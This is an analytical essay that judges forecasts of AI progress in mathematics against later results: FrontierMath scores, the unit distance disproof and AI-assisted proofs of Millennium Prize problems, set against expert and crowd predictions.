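The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A quarter of its problems need an expert in the relevant specialty, so any system scoring above 75% has solved some of those, though the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

Claims about unsolved problems are harder to make precise. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields. Most of the public debate has been about how strong a claim to substitute for each "some", and a reviewer has to fill in each one before judging a forecast.

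By May 2026, a fairly strong version was true. AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that they would have recommended the paper containing the disproof to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

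On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems then still open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The proof shows that it need not, because a fluid at rest, driven by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

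The Navier–Stokes problem counts as solved for the purpose of judging forecasts of what AI could do. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as solved. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) more cautiously said that the problem "may finally have been resolved". Todd wrote in late October that formal validation could take several years, which made sense for the prize process but not for the computer check. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

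It is less clear how much the AI did by itself. Quanta Magazine describes 10,000 autonomous agents working under mathematicians' direction, while the European Mathematical Society credits the solution to mathematicians and AI models together. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and that OpenAI started only after it received information about their work. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its public release. The dispute matters for any forecast that required AI to work independently.

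The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, worked out with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

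### What people had forecast

The most pessimistic forecast came from AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, the survey took place in December, and the respondents' median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

The wording probably covers more than the Millennium problems. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the task in the 2023 edition was "solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem". If the 2024 edition kept that wording, a less famous problem could count, though the plural "problems" suggests that one would not be enough. By November 2026, AI had met the description on either reading, about 28 years early.

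The 2023 researchers had expected the task to take 27 years, until 2050. So the median date moved about four years later in a year when AI came within a point of Olympiad gold. This fits Alexander's suspicion that many experts answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. The 2023 researchers also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and the unit distance result came in less than three.

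A median date doesn't say how likely the researchers thought a solution by September 2026 was. If the chance was the same every year and reached 50% after 30 years, then over the 21 months from the survey it was

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, a penalty of 4.6 bits. Other forecasters at the time had similar expectations. On a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 people gave a median of 1% for a solution before July 2025. Continuing at that rate would give less than 3% by September 2026.

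Forecasters did much better on FrontierMath over one year, and the AI Digest survey's median for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. But according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 had a median below the 24% that o3 scored in December 2024, so o3 beat their forecast a year early. The accuracy of the overall median depended on respondents who had seen o3's score.

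The LEAP panel looked further ahead in mid-2025, when the best score measured by Epoch AI was 19%. Murphy and colleagues asked each person for a median and for the range that had a 50% chance of containing the result:

| FrontierMath at the end of | Median expert forecast | Typical expert's 50% interval | Median public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% |
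| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% |

The result for 2025 was just inside the experts' interval. The 94% of September 2026 was above the top of their interval for 2030.

Todd's forecast of 32% probably belongs in the first row, although Todd describes it as a forecast for the end of 2026. The organisers asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, and 32% is close to the experts' median for January 2026. A straight line between the experts' medians passes through 43% at the end of 2026, so 32% would have been low for that date. Yet Todd recalls being more bullish than most, and Todd's 97% for 2030 was far above the panel's median. If Todd meant January 2026, the forecast was about nine points too low, which is an ordinary error.

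Todd's forecast for the Millennium problems was 7% by the end of 2027, slightly below the expert panel's median of 10%. Todd now calls the 7% estimate "woefully off", but the two forecasts differ by only half a bit.

A few people expected much more. Computers had surpassed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy extrapolated that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but that the date now seems conservative. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics, according to Todd. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

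Schmidt was right about the direction, but a reviewer would need to know his probability, deadline and reasons to judge the forecast. The same applies to Marcus's dismissal. The July 2025 evidence did not support him if he meant that AI had almost no chance of solving important open problems within a few years, but he had a better case if he was rejecting a particular date.

### The evidence as it arrived

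All of the items in the table were public. The last column gives the reading that seemed natural at the time.

| Date | Evidence | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AI scores 28 of 42 at the Olympiad, a point short of gold | Faster progress |
| December 2024 | OpenAI reports 24% on FrontierMath for o3 | Much faster |
| January 2025 | Google DeepMind's head says a Millennium solution is close | Faster, if believed |
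| April 2025 | Epoch AI's best measured FrontierMath score is 19% | Slower than o3's score implied |
| June 2025 | The Clay Institute's president says AI is very far from such problems | Slower |
| July 2025 | AI scores 35 at the Olympiad, which is gold | Faster |
| August 2025 | 29% on FrontierMath, but under 10% on a harder set of problems | Mixed |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% on FrontierMath | Faster |
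| May 2026 | AI disproves the unit distance conjecture | Much faster |

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a team there was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". LEAP notes that others later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. His estimate implied a solution between January and July 2026, which was close to the actual date of September. But OpenAI's solution came from a model whose training began in late August 2026, so Hassabis could not have been describing it. His remark was evidence that people with private information thought the problem was within reach, but sensible forecasters discount a company leader's statements about his own company's work.

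Machine-checked proof was a signal about how AI could advance in mathematics. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) reports that roughly half of the AI systems with gold-level scores in 2025 used formal verification, while the others worked in ordinary language. A proof checker can verify a proof even if nobody knew the theorem was true, so in principle developers can use it to train AI on problems without known answers. The paper also suggests that going from school mathematics to research might only require "scaling up the sustained reasoning capability by some large multiple". A reviewer can assess this mechanism, but can't derive a date from it without knowing the size of the multiple.

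The main reason for doubt was the gap between solving problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Someone who writes a benchmark problem has already found a route to the answer, usually with established techniques, while an open problem may have no route that anyone could find. A mathematician on the LEAP panel pointed out that gifted students spend an afternoon on Olympiad problems, whereas a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Another expert thought AI could use known techniques to get new results, but only results that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Todd's low forecast also rested partly on this gap.

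It was a good argument in August 2025. Nothing on the public record then contradicted it directly, and GPT-5's score of 8.3% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's harder set, supported it. But it only justified expecting a delay of unknown length. Systems working in ordinary language had just reached Olympiad gold without any new architecture, so panellists who held that the current kind of AI could never solve a Millennium problem needed to explain why.

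Other reasons for doubt were weaker even at the time. One LEAP respondent wrote, "I don’t think current companies are focused on solving math", but by then AI companies had put major efforts into the Olympiad and were reporting FrontierMath scores. Another common view was that the fastest progress had passed and AI was reaching the flat part of an S-curve. If the curve describes a benchmark score between 0% and 100%, it is steepest near 50%, so a score of 19% was a reason to expect faster gains. If it describes AI progress in general, forecasters needed a reason to expect it to flatten in 2025.

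Base rates pointed to caution on the Millennium problems. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years. At one solution per 25 years, the chance of another between September 2025 and the end of 2027 was

1 − e^(−2.3/25) ≈ 0.09

The experts' 10% forecast therefore does not look dismissive, since they gave AI about the same chance of solving a problem or substantially helping to solve it as mathematicians had previously had of solving one. For FrontierMath, by contrast, the precedents suggested rapid progress. One panellist noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and concluded that FrontierMath scores could reach 70% to 80% or more by 2028.

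Scaling formulas could not settle whether the advance was foreseeable, because nobody had published one that predicted a model's ability to prove new theorems from its size or training.

### Verdicts by date

The verdicts in the table use a threshold of 20% and are based on what the public evidence supported at each cutoff. Anyone making these judgments today already knows the results, so where possible the verdicts are based on calculations from dated scores and on forecasts by people who didn't know what would happen.

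| Evidence cutoff | Level: over 90% on FrontierMath by September 2026 | Kind: important new theorems by 2030 | Date: a Millennium solution by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | No | Borderline | No |
| August 2025 | Borderline | Yes | Probably not |
| January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

#### Researchers surveyed in December 2024

The most secure verdict is that the researchers' failure to expect a Millennium solution by 2026 was excusable. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave all six open problems to a far more capable model. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, according to The Pioneer. The company still spent millions of dollars on computing, so its staff presumably thought there was some chance. But if they did not expect a solution a week before announcing one, outsiders could hardly have expected one 21 months earlier.

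The median of 2054 is harder to defend, because it came after an Olympiad silver medal and was later than the previous year's median. Still, better reasoning about the long run would have changed the forecast for 2026 very little. If the researchers had halved the wait to 15 years, the same constant-rate calculation would give about 8% by September 2026. They had agreed only to answer a survey, so they deserve little blame even if they reasoned poorly.

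The researchers should have given this kind of ability a higher chance of arriving by 2030, but how much higher is uncertain. If the chance is constant each year, their long median forecast implies a probability of about 13% by then, while the Olympiad result might have justified about 20%. The difference is too small for a firm verdict. That could change if the individual answers show that most researchers gave essentially no chance before 2035. They would then have been much too certain, and the constant-rate calculation would make their forecasts look better than they were.

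The survey did not ask about FrontierMath. When the best score was 2%, hardly anyone had grounds to assign a 20% probability to a score above 90% within two years. Forecasters had better grounds after o3's result in late December, though that figure came from OpenAI, and Epoch AI's own best measurement was still lower four months later. A pre-o3 public record of AI making real progress on research problems would overturn this verdict, and perhaps the one on new theorems.

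#### Forecasters in August 2025

The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2025 was reasonable, but its forecast for the end of 2027 was too low on the evidence it had. The best FrontierMath score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month. At that rate, the score would reach 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The experts' medians were 31% and 55%, so they expected progress to slow sharply after 2025. Even the top of their typical interval for 2027, 70%, was below the 77% projection.

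Some panellists gave reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the scarcity of good mathematical data, and one of those reasons could have been right. But none was strong enough to justify leaving the existing trend outside the middle half of the forecast. Anyone could have extended the trend line in a few minutes, so this part of the miss was avoidable. Since the panellists were experts paid to answer, it was also a modest failure of care.

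However, the line gives 50% for September 2026, not 94%, while extending the same two scores in log-odds gives 98%. A forecaster who gave the steeper curve a one-in-five chance would be exactly at the threshold, so the verdict is borderline. Someone could test it by collecting other difficult benchmarks on which the best score had recently passed 20%, including those on which progress then stalled, and counting how many passed 90% within 17 months. The jump was foreseeable in August 2025 if a third of them did, but not if fewer than one in ten did.

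A Millennium solution by the end of 2026 probably falls short of the threshold even on an optimistic reading. The most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least 50% by 2030. For someone at exactly 50%, a constant rate implies

1 − 0.5^(1.3/5.3) ≈ 0.16

by the end of 2026. The prize's waiting period lowered some of the panel's forecasts, so a question purely about AI's ability might have drawn higher answers, and confidence in this verdict is only moderate. It would change if Hassabis turned out to have a good record of such statements before 2025, because forecasters would then have had reason to discount his remark less.

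It was foreseeable that AI would prove important new theorems by 2030. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by then, which is much harder, and mathematicians could see that Olympiad results were improving quickly without relying on the companies' claims. Todd's 7% for 2027 was compatible with this. It was a low but defensible estimate of timing, and trailing the panel by half a bit is not evidence of bad judgement.

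#### Anyone who still held those views in early 2026

By January 2026, the older FrontierMath forecasts were out of date. Extending 2025's progress for another year gives a score between 57% and 96% at the end of 2026, and even the lowest figure is above the 55% that experts had forecast for a year later. The estimate depends on whether the starting score for 2025 includes o3's result (24%) or not (2%), and on whether progress is extended in percentage points or in log-odds.

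People who had a duty to keep their forecasts current and still expected 55% at the end of 2027 were therefore at fault, unless they had a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Confidence in this verdict is high, but it would fall if evidence showed that test problems had leaked into training data and inflated the 2025 scores, because part of the apparent trend would then not have been real.

People who relied on official summaries have some excuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cited GPT-5's score of about 25% as a sign of rapid progress, although the best score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. A minister's adviser could reasonably start from that report, but an adviser who specialised in AI should have checked a figure that was changing so fast.

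The doubt about new ideas remained reasonable for a few more months. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, written in November 2026, places a "phase transition" in AI's reasoning in the previous eight or nine months, so it began around February or March. In January, it was still reasonable to wait for AI to settle an important conjecture before expecting it to settle others. By June, it had settled one. In the *Remarks* on that result, the mathematician who had praised the proof bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. AI did so within four months. The bet is useful evidence because it came before Navier–Stokes and rested on a proof that anyone could read.

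The Metaculus crowd's probability that AI would independently solve a Millennium problem before 2030 fell only from 26.8% in August 2025 to 26.5% in June 2026, after the unit distance result, and its median date moved four months later, to December 2035. The question had only 17 forecasters, and the most likely explanation for the small change is that few of them had returned to it. They were volunteers with no obligation to update, but anyone who presented the number as current should have checked when the forecasters had last revised their predictions.

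Some doubts outlasted all of these results, and a reviewer should judge each by what it predicted. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that the creative core of mathematics is conceptual discovery and understanding, which go beyond proving theorems. Solutions to existing problems don't refute that, but they do refute the LEAP respondents who said that a Millennium problem was out of reach for AI because it required new concepts. Either the proof needed no new concepts or the AI helped to supply them.

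A different expectation is easier to test. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (October 2026) recounts that several mathematicians predicted the large AI laboratories would "give up on mathematics soon". That is a forecast about the companies' priorities, and by October 2026 they had spent millions of dollars on a single problem.
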